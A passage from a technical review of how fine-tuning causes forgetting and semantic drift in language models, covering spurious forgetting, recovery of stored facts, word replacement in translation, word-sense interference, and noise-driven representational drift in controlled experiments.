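2. It practised answering questions about people from the same group, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This is the old task. It taught the model to answer questions, but no new facts.
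3. It learned to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 people it had never met. This is the new task, and here the model had to learn the facts from the answers.

Within the first 150 steps of the new task, accuracy on the old one fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Each step used 48 questions, so by then the model had seen only 7,200 of the 120,000 new answers. Storing so few facts seems very unlikely to have wiped out almost all the old ones.

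To find out whether the lost ability was still stored, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in its training. They trained each copy for one pass on half of the old task's questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of training on the new task scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They treat performance as the sum of knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task, and argue that the model mainly lost alignment. "Task alignment" is a little vague here. Both tasks use the same questions in the same form, so the model can't have forgotten what an answer should look like.

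The fall to 10% is in the probability the model gives the first token of the right answer, while the 96% counts only answers that are fully right. This difference in measures shouldn't exaggerate the recovery, since a complete answer is harder to get right than its first token. Zheng and colleagues also report a final score of 11% on the old task without recovery training, and by default they score complete answers.

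Smaller learning rates delayed the fall to 600 or 1,000 steps but didn't prevent it. The fall also happened when the new task combined two questions into one. There was much less forgetting when each new task involved only a few people.

### Did the model relearn the answers?

Half of the old questions is a lot of retraining, and a model could relearn an ability from them even if none of it was still stored. For example, a model that had lost all of its French could learn a good deal from half of a French textbook and then do fairly well on exercises from the other half.

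The biographies prevent this because Zheng and colleagues drew the facts at random, so knowing thousands of other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out Emley's. There are 200 possible birth cities and 67,200 possible birthdays, so a model that had learned only how to answer the questions would guess about one city in 200 correctly and almost no birthdays. The employer's city follows from the employer, but the model still has to know the employer. A copy that answers 96% of the unseen questions must therefore have had the facts in its weights before the recovery training began.

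The remaining 4% might be gone, or the recovery training might not have reached it. Either way, most of the fall from nearly 100% to 11% wasn't a loss of stored facts.

The argument works only for arbitrary facts, and most of what people want a fine-tuned model to keep isn't arbitrary. Letters to landlords have much in common, so practice on some would improve the rest even if the model had lost the skill entirely. For such skills, the best available test is still how fast the ability returns, as in Luo, Lee and colleagues' experiment with French.

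Zheng and colleagues also saw signs of spurious forgetting in a full-sized model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on eight tasks in a row, including programming and mathematics. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded as it learned later ones. This is weaker evidence, because real tasks overlap and learning a later one may help with an earlier one.

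### Recovery without the old data

Palit and colleagues avoid the problem of relearning by not training on any old data. They started with OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about one billion weights, which recalled 87% of 422 facts about such things as manufacturers and headquarters. They then fine-tuned it only on new facts, either about invented people or about real products whose makers it couldn't name. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

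Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although the fine-tuning documents didn't include them. The model had originally got 54 of these facts wrong. In 47 of those cases, it had already ranked the right answer above all the other possible answers, but had given a higher probability to a continuation that wasn't an answer. Fine-tuning on many documents that state facts corrected this in some of those cases. A recall score can therefore understate how much a model has stored before fine-tuning as well as after it.

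Then recall collapsed. With the invented people, it was down to 28% after 80 steps, when the model had learned only 3% of the new facts. To see whether the old facts were still there, Palit and colleagues edited the weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by

Δ*W* = *W*(after) − *W*(before)

and one can write any such change as a sum of simple pieces, σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, in order of size. Each piece responds to the input along one direction, *v*, and adds to the output along one direction, *u*. They subtracted only the largest piece from each of the 112 matrices in the model's layers. It accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

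| New facts about | Steps | Old facts recalled (%) | Old facts, after the edit (%) | New facts recalled (%) | New facts, after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size instead, and recall of the old facts didn't change at all.

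This result is also open to objection, because some of the recovered recall could in principle come from subtracting Δ*W*, not from the fine-tuned weights. Calculating Δ*W* requires the original weights, and subtracting all of it would restore the original model even if fine-tuning had erased every fact. But the edit does more than return the model to an earlier point in its training. When the edited model knew 34% of the new facts about products, it recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% during ordinary training when the model knew the same share of the new facts.

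This objection doesn't apply to the row for invented people at 400 steps. Without any edit, recall of the old facts had risen from 28% to 38% while the model trained only on random facts about invented people, which couldn't have taught it who manufactures what. Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that the old facts share, which later training partly reverses.

Even with the edit, recall was 17 points below its original level after 400 steps on the invented people, compared with 10 points after 80 steps. Palit and colleagues interpret this as a slow erosion of individual facts. Another edit might have recovered more, so 17 points is better read as an upper limit on the lasting loss.

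With the real products, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. A benchmark would have shown only steady forgetting. Yet the edit raised recall from 55% to 79%, recovering three quarters of the loss from the original 87%.

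## Whether words lose their meanings

Task scores don't reliably show semantic drift, so researchers test word meanings directly. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at answering questions about banks without changing how it represents the word "bank", or can weaken its representation of one sense of the word without lowering its scores.

### Four tests of word meaning

The simplest test is to compare a word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. If the vectors closest to "bank" are those of "loan" and "deposit" before fine-tuning and those of "shore" and "river" afterwards, the word has moved toward its river sense.

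Neighbours reflect wording as well as meaning, though. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* compares an original sentence with a paraphrase and with a third sentence that shares most of the original's words but means something different. At every depth, models sometimes placed the original closer to the third sentence than to the paraphrase. Even models trained to compare meanings made this mistake, mostly when the third sentence changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

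A test of senses needs sentences in which people have labelled what "bank" means. One can then calculate

separation = (average cosine between uses with the same sense) − (average cosine between uses with different senses)

Measuring the separation requires both averages. Suppose the average similarity between uses of a word with the same sense rises from 0.8 to 0.9 during fine-tuning, while the average between uses with different senses rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Uses with the same sense are now more similar, but the separation has fallen from 0.3 to zero. A common variant, Word-in-Context, shows a model two sentences that contain the same word and tests whether it can tell if the word means the same thing in both.

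One can also check whether the model produces a word where it belongs and nowhere else. This is closest to what a user notices, but a model can stop producing a word it can still interpret correctly. Finally, one can ask people to rate how similar two words, such as "dinner" and "breakfast", are in a particular sentence, and correlate the ratings with the cosines between the model's vectors for those words.

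### Words that are absent from the training data

Suppose none of the film website's reviews mentions a boiler. Training can still change the vector for "boiler", and the mathematics shows when. (For simplicity, "boiler" is one token here.)

Each training step adjusts the output vector of every token *k* in proportion to the gap between its probability *p*ₖ and its target *t*ₖ. At a position with hidden state *h*, the gradient is

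gradient = (*p*ₖ − *t*ₖ) *h*

"Boiler" is never the right token, so its target is always 0 and the gradient for its output vector is *p* × *h*, where *p* is the probability of "boiler" and *h* is the hidden state. Each step can therefore only push the vector away from *h*.

An input embedding gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the input. A change to the output embedding of "boiler" therefore affects how the model processes the word as input only if the input and output embeddings share one matrix.

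| Vector of an absent word | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Input embedding, separate matrices | 0 |
| Output vector, separate matrices | *p* × *h* |
| Shared vector | *p* × *h* |

The gradient for "boiler" looks negligible. If the model gives "boiler" a probability of 0.00001 and its probability for "negative" is off by 0.5, the gradient for "negative" is 50,000 times as large, so plain gradient descent would move "boiler" 1/50,000 as far.

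But most fine-tuning uses an optimiser called Adam, which rescales gradients. What follows is a derivation from Adam's formula, not a measurement. For each number in a vector, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and a running average *v* of its square. At each step, it changes the number by

step = −η × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient stays at a constant value *g*, then *m* is *g* and √*v* is the size of *g*. They cancel, and the step is about η regardless of how small *g* is, as long as it is well above ε.

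If one entry of *h* is 0.5, the gradient for the matching entry of "boiler" is 0.000005. Adam then moves that entry by 99.8% of the learning rate η, almost as far as it moves the same entry of "negative". If η is 0.00005, a thousand steps in the same direction move the entry by about 0.05. If a typical embedding entry is about 0.1, that is half its size.

Real movement will usually be smaller, because the gradient's sign varies from text to text, so positive and negative values partly cancel in *m* but not in *v*. The step also shrinks, to about 5% of η, if the probability of "boiler" drops to one in a billion, because the gradient then falls below ε. In a narrow task, the hidden states before each "positive" or "negative" are probably much alike, which keeps the gradient's sign steady, so less cancels. But the model also soon learns that no other word can follow, which makes the gradient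 tiny.

The gradients cancel least along directions that all the hidden states share, so words absent from the reviews should mostly move together, away from the average hidden state. If neither "boiler" nor "radiator" occurs in the reviews, the two would stay close to each other, but their distances from words that do occur would change. This is more like the shift in the four-word example than like the scrambling.

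The derivation would help explain why freezing only the parts of the output head with the weakest training signal prevented up to half of the forgetting in Han and colleagues' models.

### GPT-2 and film reviews

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, shares its input and output embeddings. In an informal experiment from 2025, a small version of it learned to predict the text of film reviews together with their labels. On 200 test reviews, its accuracy at naming the sentiment rose from 45.5% to 96%. (The first figure is no worse than chance, since guessing on 200 reviews often gives a result between 43% and 57%.)

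The embeddings that moved most included several swear words, which often signal a reviewer's opinion. But they also included "nigerian", "canon" and some strings of odd characters. Most of these are presumably rare in film reviews, so the derivation would predict their movement, although nobody checked how often they occurred.

The experiment also seemed to show that the model had forgotten ordinary English. Its perplexity on neutral text rose from 161 to about 49,800. A perplexity of N means that the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among N equally likely tokens at each step. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the final perplexity is close to what it would get by giving every token the same probability.

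That is hard to believe of a model just trained on thousands of English reviews, and it doesn't fit the other figures published with it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 161 | 49,802 |
| Average log probability of the next token, implied by the perplexity | −5.1 | −10.8 |
| Average log probability of words unrelated to sentiment | −16.2 | −15.4 |
| Average entropy | 4.37 | 4.73 |

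The write-up concludes that training suppressed words unrelated to sentiment and concentrated the model's predictions on fewer tokens. But the log probability of those words went up by 0.7, which means their probability roughly doubled. The entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions, also went up. If the entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, a value of 4.73 corresponds to a choice between about 113 equally likely tokens. The model would have to be confidently wrong almost all the time to also have a perplexity of 49,802, so an error in calculating the perplexity seems more likely.

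The evidence for a rearranged vocabulary is mainly a pair of two-dimensional plots, in which the embeddings look orderly before fine-tuning and scattered after it. t-SNE, the method used to make the plots, is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it distorts larger distances and lays out each model's embeddings from scratch. Two plots can therefore look very different even if most words have kept their neighbours. Counting how many neighbours each word kept in the original embedding space would have been a better test. The experiment shows that GPT-2 learned the task and that some embeddings moved, but it does not show that any word changed its meaning.

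### What replaces a forgotten word

Translation gives much better evidence about absent words, because a reference translation shows which word belongs in each place. Saunders and DeNeefe (2024), in *Domain adapted machine translation*, trained one model to translate from German to English and another from English to Japanese. They then fine-tuned copies on eight specialised collections, deliberately training long enough to cause forgetting, and had the copies translate general news.

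To find the forgotten words, they counted how often each model used a token that also occurs in the reference translation of the same passage:

forgotten use = Σ max(correct uses before − correct uses after, 0) / uses in the references

If the original model correctly writes "week" and the fine-tuned one writes "month", that adds one to the sum. Words that only the fine-tuned model gets right don't lower the sum. The table shows some of the English words that models often replaced, with the number of times each word occurs in the fine-tuning data.

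| Fine-tuned on | Original model's word | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Software texts | Trump (0) | Donald (7) |
| The Koran | week (0) | month (35) |
| The Koran | Internet (0) | web (1) |
| Law | euros (39) | EUR (4,988) |
| Medicine | billion (0) | million (464) |
| Medicine | game (0) | match (5) |
| Subtitles | autumn (16) | fall (477) |

Some of these replacements are harmless, but a model that turns billions into millions is useless for financial news. The replacement always contained at least one token from the fine-tuning data. Models less often replaced words that did occur in the data, and then only with far more common ones.

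The new words had usually occurred in completely different contexts in the training data. In the software texts, "Donald" is either the computer scientist Donald Knuth or part of a name like McDonald. The only "web" in the Koran data is a spider's, and "match" is only ever a verb in the medical texts. The models can't have learned from these examples that "match" means a game. Training seems to have made the tokens more likely in general, even where nothing in the German sentence warranted them.

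The margin identity suggests why a model keeps some words that are absent from the fine-tuning data. Training lowers the score of "week" and raises that of "month", and if the two words fit almost equally well, a small shift in scores is enough to change the answer. A word with no close substitute is less likely to be replaced. The Koran model replaced "England" with "United Kingdom" in 10 of 14 places and seems to have left it out in the other four. But it kept "genes", which was also absent from the data. The nearest word in the data was "species", which is rare there and a poor substitute.

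The next table shows how the rate of forgetting depends on whether a token occurs in the fine-tuning data. Coverage is the share of the model's output vocabulary that occurs at least once in that data. The fall in quality is measured in COMET, an automatic score. The original models scored 0.54 for English and 0.43 for Japanese.

| Fine-tuned on | Coverage (%) | Fall in quality | Forgotten use, absent tokens (%) | Forgotten use, present tokens (%) |
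|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 52 | 0.11 | 37 | 7 |
| The Koran | 23 | 0.78 | 60 | 17 |
| Law | 59 | 0.08 | 27 | 7 |
| Medicine | 48 | 0.16 | 47 | 9 |
| Subtitles | 62 | 0.09 | 11 | 9 |
| TED talks (Japanese) | 62 | 0.07 | 34 | 14 |
| Kyoto articles (Japanese) | 72 | 0.06 | 65 | 11 |
| Business dialogues (Japanese) | 29 | 0.29 | 49 | 12 |

Every model forgot absent tokens at a higher rate than present ones. These rates understate the loss, because the denominator includes words that the original model already got wrong. But forgetting some tokens makes no difference to a reader. For example, the Koran model stopped writing "October" as a single token and instead joined "oc" and "tober", because "oc" occurs in its data.

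The model fine-tuned on Kyoto articles had the highest rate for absent tokens and the smallest fall in quality. Its data covered nearly all the tokens in the test, so the few absent ones barely affected the overall score. Across the eight collections, coverage had a rank correlation of −0.9 with the fall in quality. The two smallest collections also had the lowest coverage, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that missing words cause the damage.

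Two further experiments make that more convincing. When Saunders and DeNeefe added general sentences that contained the missing tokens, the medical model used "billion" correctly everywhere the original had. In a brief test, they also fine-tuned an English-to-German model on general text after removing the informal words for "you". The model then used only the formal ones.

All of this evidence is about the models' output, so the Koran model may still represent the German word for "week" well but translate it into the wrong English word.

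### The sense learned last

A word can also stay in the training data but appear in only one of its senses. The effect is easiest to see in word2vec, a small network from 2013 that learns by predicting the words around each word. It stores a single vector per word, so the fish and the guitar senses of "bass" have the same vector.

Dachapally and Jones, in *Catastrophic Interference in Neural Embedding Models*, made up 8,000 sentences such as "man catch bass" and "woman play bass", half of them about fish and half about guitars. They trained word2vec on the same sentences in different orders, 200 times each, and compared "bass" with two words that have only one sense in these sentences, "trout" and "acoustic". When the order was random, "bass" was equally similar to both. When the fish sentences came first and the guitar sentences second, its similarity to "trout" dropped to almost zero. When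 the guitar sentences came first, its similarity to "acoustic" dropped instead.

The later sense dominated even when it was only a third as common as the earlier one. Dachapally and Jones then used 14 real words with two distinct meanings, such as "gum" and "firm", in a large collection of school textbooks. Each word again moved toward the sense that came last, and a rare sense could outweigh a common one, but this time the earlier sense left a clear trace.

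Mannering and Jones (2019), in *Insulating Distributional Semantic Models from Catastrophic Interference*, tried to prevent this with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier learning. It made almost no difference, however strong the penalty was. A strong enough penalty should stop the important weights from moving at all, so the result may reflect how the penalty was calculated in this network. Mannering and Jones suggest that the method protects a model's predictions, whereas word senses depend on its internal vectors.

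A different kind of model did not lose the earlier senses of words. It gives each word a fixed random vector and represents a word's meaning as the sum of the vectors of all the words that have appeared next to it. Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, a later sense can't displace an earlier one.

Modern language models still learn by correcting errors, but their layers can produce different hidden states for "bass" when it means the fish and when it means the guitar. Training on one sense could therefore leave the other mostly unchanged.

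*Perturbation* (2026) trained models to replace an ambiguous word in one sentence with a made-up word, "glam", and examined the effect on other sentences containing the ambiguous word. Across 20 words and five models, the effects tended to separate the word's senses. This is some evidence that what a model learns about one sense carries over more to uses of that sense than to uses of the other. However, the changes to the models were very small compared with a full round of fine-tuning, and in word2vec, a new sense that dominates thousands of examples can displace the old one.

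### New facts about similar names

Training a model on new facts can similarly disturb its recall of old ones, even when the old names never appear in the training data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* shows this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. After fine-tuning on questions it could already answer, the model still got 96% of a separate set of familiar questions right. When half of the training questions were ones it couldn't already answer, it got only 78% right.

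To find out which old facts a model forgets, the researchers made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Its score on familiar questions fell 39 points after it learned a million name-like places, but at most 4 points after it learned identifiers, however many there were.

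They then replaced one or two pieces of each name with random ones, which gave four degrees of resemblance to real cities. Each version of the model learned 10,000 facts.

| Invented places | Average cosine with real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost on familiar questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
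| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simple model of memory explains the order. It treats the network as one matrix that turns a place's vector *k* into scores for countries. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then changes the score of any country *y* for an old city by

change = η × *u*ᵧ · (*u*Greece − *ū*) × (*k*new · *k*old)

where *ū* is the average of the countries' output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The old city enters only through the last factor, the overlap between the two places' vectors.

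Suppose all the place vectors have length 1, and this step raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 1 for Bergadena. If Milan's vector has a cosine of 0.71 with Bergadena's, the step raises Greece's relative score for Milan by 0.71. If Italy was ahead by 0.6 for Milan, the model now places Milan in Greece. With a cosine of 0.45, the model would still place Milan in Italy.

Thousands of new facts push in different directions and partly cancel out. According to the model, the typical disturbance to an old fact therefore grows with the square root of

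*S* = number of new facts × average squared overlap

This gives the right order for the four kinds of name, but with the cosines in the table it fails when the number of facts differs. *S* is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or roughly 200,000, for a million identifiers, and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

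The cosines probably overstate how much identifiers overlap with cities, since a model's hidden states tend to share a large common component. The researchers claim only that their model predicts the order, not the amount. The graded experiment is still good evidence that resemblance matters. A lack of storage space would hardly explain the result, because a million identifiers need storing too.

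The hidden states of real places also drifted about twice as far, measured by cosine, when the new names resembled them. The internal representation of Milan therefore probably changed along with the answer. But a wrong answer doesn't prove the model has lost the fact, and the researchers accept that training may have damaged only its ability to recall it.

### Less variety in what words suggest

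Words also have associations, which differ from person to person. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied whether alignment training, which teaches a model from human or AI preferences between answers, makes these associations more uniform. They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion weights, where only one model in each pair had this training.

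In one experiment, they had each model name the colour it most associates with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". They simulated 150 people per model, for example by starting the prompt with a description of someone's age, home town and job, and collected two answers from each. If everyone has the same associations, two answers from one person will differ about as much as answers from two people. Murthy and colleagues therefore measured diversity for each word as

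diversity = average over people of |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

Humans scored 15.8, and no model came close. Alignment training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, only 3% of the human score. For a word like "optimism", people chose many colours, while models chose only a handful.

The other experiment used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one concept of a finch. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. The estimates for most language models were well below both figures, and alignment training lowered them by a further 0.08. Unlike people, the models didn't show more disagreement over politicians than over animals. The two Gemma models were exceptions to the effect of alignment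 training in parts of both experiments.

The measures may reflect noise as much as differences in concepts. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question raised diversity more than describing a person did, and scrambled text shouldn't give a model a new concept of a finch. Alignment training is also much broader than training on a narrow task. The study is therefore decent evidence that preference training makes a model's answers about words more uniform, but not that the words lose their meanings, because a model that always associates jealousy with green still understands the word well enough.

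### Fine-tuning that sharpens meanings

Fine-tuning can also make a model's word meanings more accurate, at least if the task is about meaning. *MULTISEM at SemEval-2020 Task 3* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2020) fine-tuned BERT models to recognise whether a word means the same in two sentences, and compared their output with human ratings of how similar two words are in context. For example, people rated "dinner" and "breakfast" as less similar in a sentence about a dinner bell than in one about hotel meals.

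The table shows two correlation-based scores for how well each model's cosines matched those ratings. The first is for the change in similarity between two contexts, and the second is for similarity within one context.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Change between contexts | Similarity in one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | – | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| English BERT | Same or different sense | 0.760 | 0.689 |
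| English BERT | Paraphrases | 0.751 | 0.669 |
| Finnish BERT | – | 0.577 | 0.671 |
| Finnish BERT | Paraphrases | 0.550 | 0.568 |
| Multilingual BERT, tested on Finnish | – | 0.677 | 0.388 |
| Multilingual BERT, tested on Finnish | Paraphrases | 0.718 | 0.286 |

In English, both kinds of training helped. In Finnish, three of the four scores fell, even though Garí Soler and Apidianaki picked the best layer after seeing the results. They had no Finnish data for choosing the training settings and reused the ones that had worked for English, and the Finnish test had only 24 pairs of contexts. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence of harm, but they show that training a model on word meaning doesn't guarantee that it will represent meaning better.

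In *On the Relation Between Fine-Tuning, Topological Properties, and Task Performance*, Yavas, Bernard and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on broad word senses, such as "animal" for bass the fish and "artifact" for bass the guitar. One method, contrastive learning, pulls together the vectors of words with the same broad sense and pushes the others apart. The last column below shows accuracy on the Word-in-Context test, using only the cosine between the vectors for two uses of a word.

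| Model | Average cosine, same broad sense | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.33 | 63.2 |
| BERT, after contrastive learning | 0.72 | 64.7 |
| BERT, one shared direction removed | 0.04 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 61.2 |
| RoBERTa, after contrastive learning | 0.71 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa, one shared direction removed | 0.07 | 63.2 |

Contrastive learning more than doubled the cosine similarity between BERT's vectors for words with the same broad sense, but BERT's accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. RoBERTa's accuracy also rose, even though its cosine similarity for such words fell. RoBERTa's original vectors were all so alike that a high similarity meant very little, so a test of senses also has to compare uses with different senses.

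For the rows with one shared direction removed, Yavas and colleagues subtracted the average vector from the original models' vectors, then removed the direction with the most variance. This adds no knowledge of word senses, yet it produced more than half of RoBERTa's gain. The fine-tuned scores also come from the best of several settings, so the true benefit of training on senses may be even smaller.

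The format of the training examples also matters. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on people's ratings of how strongly they experience concepts through each sense, such as sight or touch. Training it to predict the ratings brought it much closer to human judgements and changed which concepts it represented best. Training it in a question-and-answer format improved it very little.

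### Word senses in recent models

Most recent tests of word senses examine a model as it is. *Inspicio* (2026), a work on historical languages, summarises several of these tests and reports that larger models identify senses more accurately, and that the best ones perform almost as well as specialised systems but still make mistakes on rare or subtle senses. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes the same weakness with infrequent senses.

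The scores also depend on the test format. Models in *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) were better at judging whether two uses of a word share a sense when the prompt listed the possible senses. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) prompted three large models to sort uses of a word into senses without such a list, which is much harder, and the results were mediocre.

Some researchers test models before and after fine-tuning, but on the skill they have just trained. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) reports that small Qwen and Llama models got better at identifying word senses after training on examples. Gemma-3-4B seemed to get worse, because it had started to write longer explanations and the automatic score compared them with short reference definitions. The apparent decline disappeared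 when the model only had to choose from a list of senses.

Few studies test how well a model from 2025 or 2026 distinguishes word senses before and after it is fine-tuned on an unrelated task, such as classifying film reviews. Rare senses would be a good place to look for damage because models already have difficulty with them. The right sense probably scores only slightly higher than a more common one, so a small change to the model could reverse their order.

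## How forgetting unfolds in small controlled models

Nobody has a complete list of what a large pretrained model has learned. If it fails a question after fine-tuning, it may never have learned the answer, and if it later gets the question right, it may have inferred the answer from something else it learned. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the data. When they write a grammar themselves, they know every rule the model had to learn and which ones the fine-tuning data leave out. When they draw facts at random, as Zheng and colleagues did with their biographies, a model can't reconstruct a lost fact from the ones it still has. The models can also be very small, which makes it practical to fine-tune them for millions of steps.

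### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The English-French model stopped writing French before its hidden states deteriorated. Luo, Lee and colleagues had first found this order of events with an invented grammar, and the English-French experiment was a follow-up.

The grammar has 24 symbols. A sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, so the final sentence has 16 tokens. Every symbol has six possible pairs in each round, which are synonyms because they all stand for that symbol. No pair stands for two different symbols, so one can trace any sentence back to the symbol it started from.

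Making a sentence takes 15 replacements, so there are 24 × 6¹⁵ possible sentences, or about 11 trillion. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on 128 million of these sentences. The sample was far too small for the model to memorise the language, so it had to learn the rules. For fine-tuning, they kept three of the six pairs for every symbol in every round and generated new sentences with only those, so the data was less varied but introduced no new rules.

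Suppose letters can open with either "Dear Sir" or "Good morning", and we fine-tune a model on letters that all open with "Dear Sir". The model might stop writing "Good morning", or it might stop recognising "Good morning" as a greeting. Luo and colleagues measured both kinds of change.

To test the output, they had the model write sentences and measured the share of replacements that used a deleted rule, which starts at 50%. To test the representation, they swapped one of the pairs in a sentence for a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states near the end of the two versions. These should be nearly identical, because a letter should continue in much the same way after either greeting. They also measured how well the model predicted the last token of a sentence when most of the preceding text followed deleted rules.

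### Output changes long before representations

The share of deleted rules in the sentences the model generated soon fell to almost zero. For orders of magnitude more steps, the hidden states stayed nearly identical, and the model still used deleted rules well when they appeared in its input. After that, its hidden states began to represent a deleted synonym as if it were a different symbol, and its predictions after deleted rules got worse at the same time.

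By itself, a gap between the hidden states for two synonyms could mean that the model had moved its representation of "Good morning" without losing the meaning. The worse predictions show that the model had also become less able to use the phrase.

The output changed in order, starting with the rules that produce the final tokens and ending with those that replace the first symbol. The change took time proportional to 3^(ℓ/2) for rules ℓ levels above the tokens, where 3 is the number of pairs kept for each symbol. The rules at the top therefore took about 5.2 times as long as those at the bottom. A choice at the top affects the next token only through several further choices, so deleting one of its options changes the token's probability less and gives a weaker training signal. Luo and colleagues can justify this calculation only for the bottom level, and why it works for the others is an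 open problem.

The model's representations began to deteriorate at three different levels at about the same time, although it had learned them one level at a time in pretraining.

In one experiment, researchers gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sentence that used many deleted rules and let it write the rest. The model correctly identified what the first half stood for, but continued almost entirely with kept rules. So if a prompt fails to bring back an old behaviour in a recovery test on a larger model, that doesn't show that the model no longer understands the behaviour.

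In the other, they retrained the model on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules returned to its output. This took longer after longer fine-tuning, and the delay was already growing while the representations were still intact. Fine-tuning had steadily lowered the probability of the deleted rules, and retraining had to reverse that. At the bottom level, relearning took longer than learning from scratch. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence of lost representations unless another test also shows the loss, though these relearning figures come from a single random seed.

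### Steady pushes and accumulated noise

One loss is much slower than the other because, according to Luo and colleagues, a steady push changes the output, while random noise gradually degrades the representations.

Each training step uses a random batch of sentences, so its gradient is the average gradient over all possible sentences plus some noise. The average gradient consistently pushes the model to stop using the deleted rules in its output. But if it neither helps nor harms the model's representations of those rules, only the noise changes those representations.

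The optimiser Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate η at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. If every step has the same sign, the weight has moved after *t* steps by

steady distance = η × *t*

If the signs are random, the steps mostly cancel. Write the total movement as the sum of *t* steps, each either +η or −η. When we square this sum, the product of any two different steps is as often positive as negative, so on average only the *t* squares remain, and each of them is η². The typical movement is therefore

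noise distance = √(*t* × η²) = η × √*t*

(Adam averages recent gradients, which makes each step smaller but spreads a gradient's effect over several steps. Over a long run, the total is about the same.)

Now suppose a change in the model requires a weight to move a distance *D*. A steady push needs *D*/η steps, and noise needs (*D*/η)². For a distance of 0.01, this gives:

| Learning rate | Steps with a steady push | Steps with noise alone |
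|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0003 | 33 | 1,111 |

Tripling the learning rate makes the steady change 3 times as fast and the noisy change 9 times as fast. The table also shows how the two losses can occur at very different times even if both require the weights to move the same distance.

Luo and colleagues tested this prediction with learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The three output curves coincided when plotted against *t* × η, and the representation curves did so against *t* × η², as a linear probe confirmed. Neither set coincided under the other scaling. Late in fine-tuning, the total distance from the pretrained weights also grew roughly in proportion to √*t*, as it should if noise causes the growth.

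The researchers also tested whether the continuing push against deleted rules slowly damages their representations. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already more than 8 below the highest (at least about 3,000 times less probable). The share of deleted rules in the output then stopped falling, as expected, but the representations deteriorated on exactly the same schedule as before. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that noise causes the slow deterioration in this model.

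### Noise in larger models

*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) describes a similar drift, in which noise in learning can keep changing a network's representations long after its performance has settled, and compares it with drift in the brain.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B through pretraining at a constant learning rate and measured how it represented 169 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. The set of neurons that responded most to each element kept changing, although a linear probe could still identify the elements with over 99% accuracy. Wilam also measured how far the weights moved in one layer. Over 1,000 steps, they moved 51% to 67% of the distance predicted by η × √*t*, the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they moved 65%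 of the predicted distance early in pretraining but only 30% late in pretraining.

So real weights can move somewhat like a confined random walk, in which later steps partly undo earlier ones. The probe's lasting success is consistent with the grammar experiment because OpenCoder's data continued to include `for` loops. Any noise that damaged the model's ability to use them would have raised the loss, and training would have corrected the damage. Fine-tuning on a narrow task doesn't correct such damage to the abilities it leaves out.

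Short fine-tuning runs may look quite different. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 4 billion weights on a reasoning task. With evolution strategies, which change the weights by trying random variations, the weights' total movement was within 4% of that expected from a random walk. With a gradient-based method run for 79 steps, the movement didn't follow a random walk.

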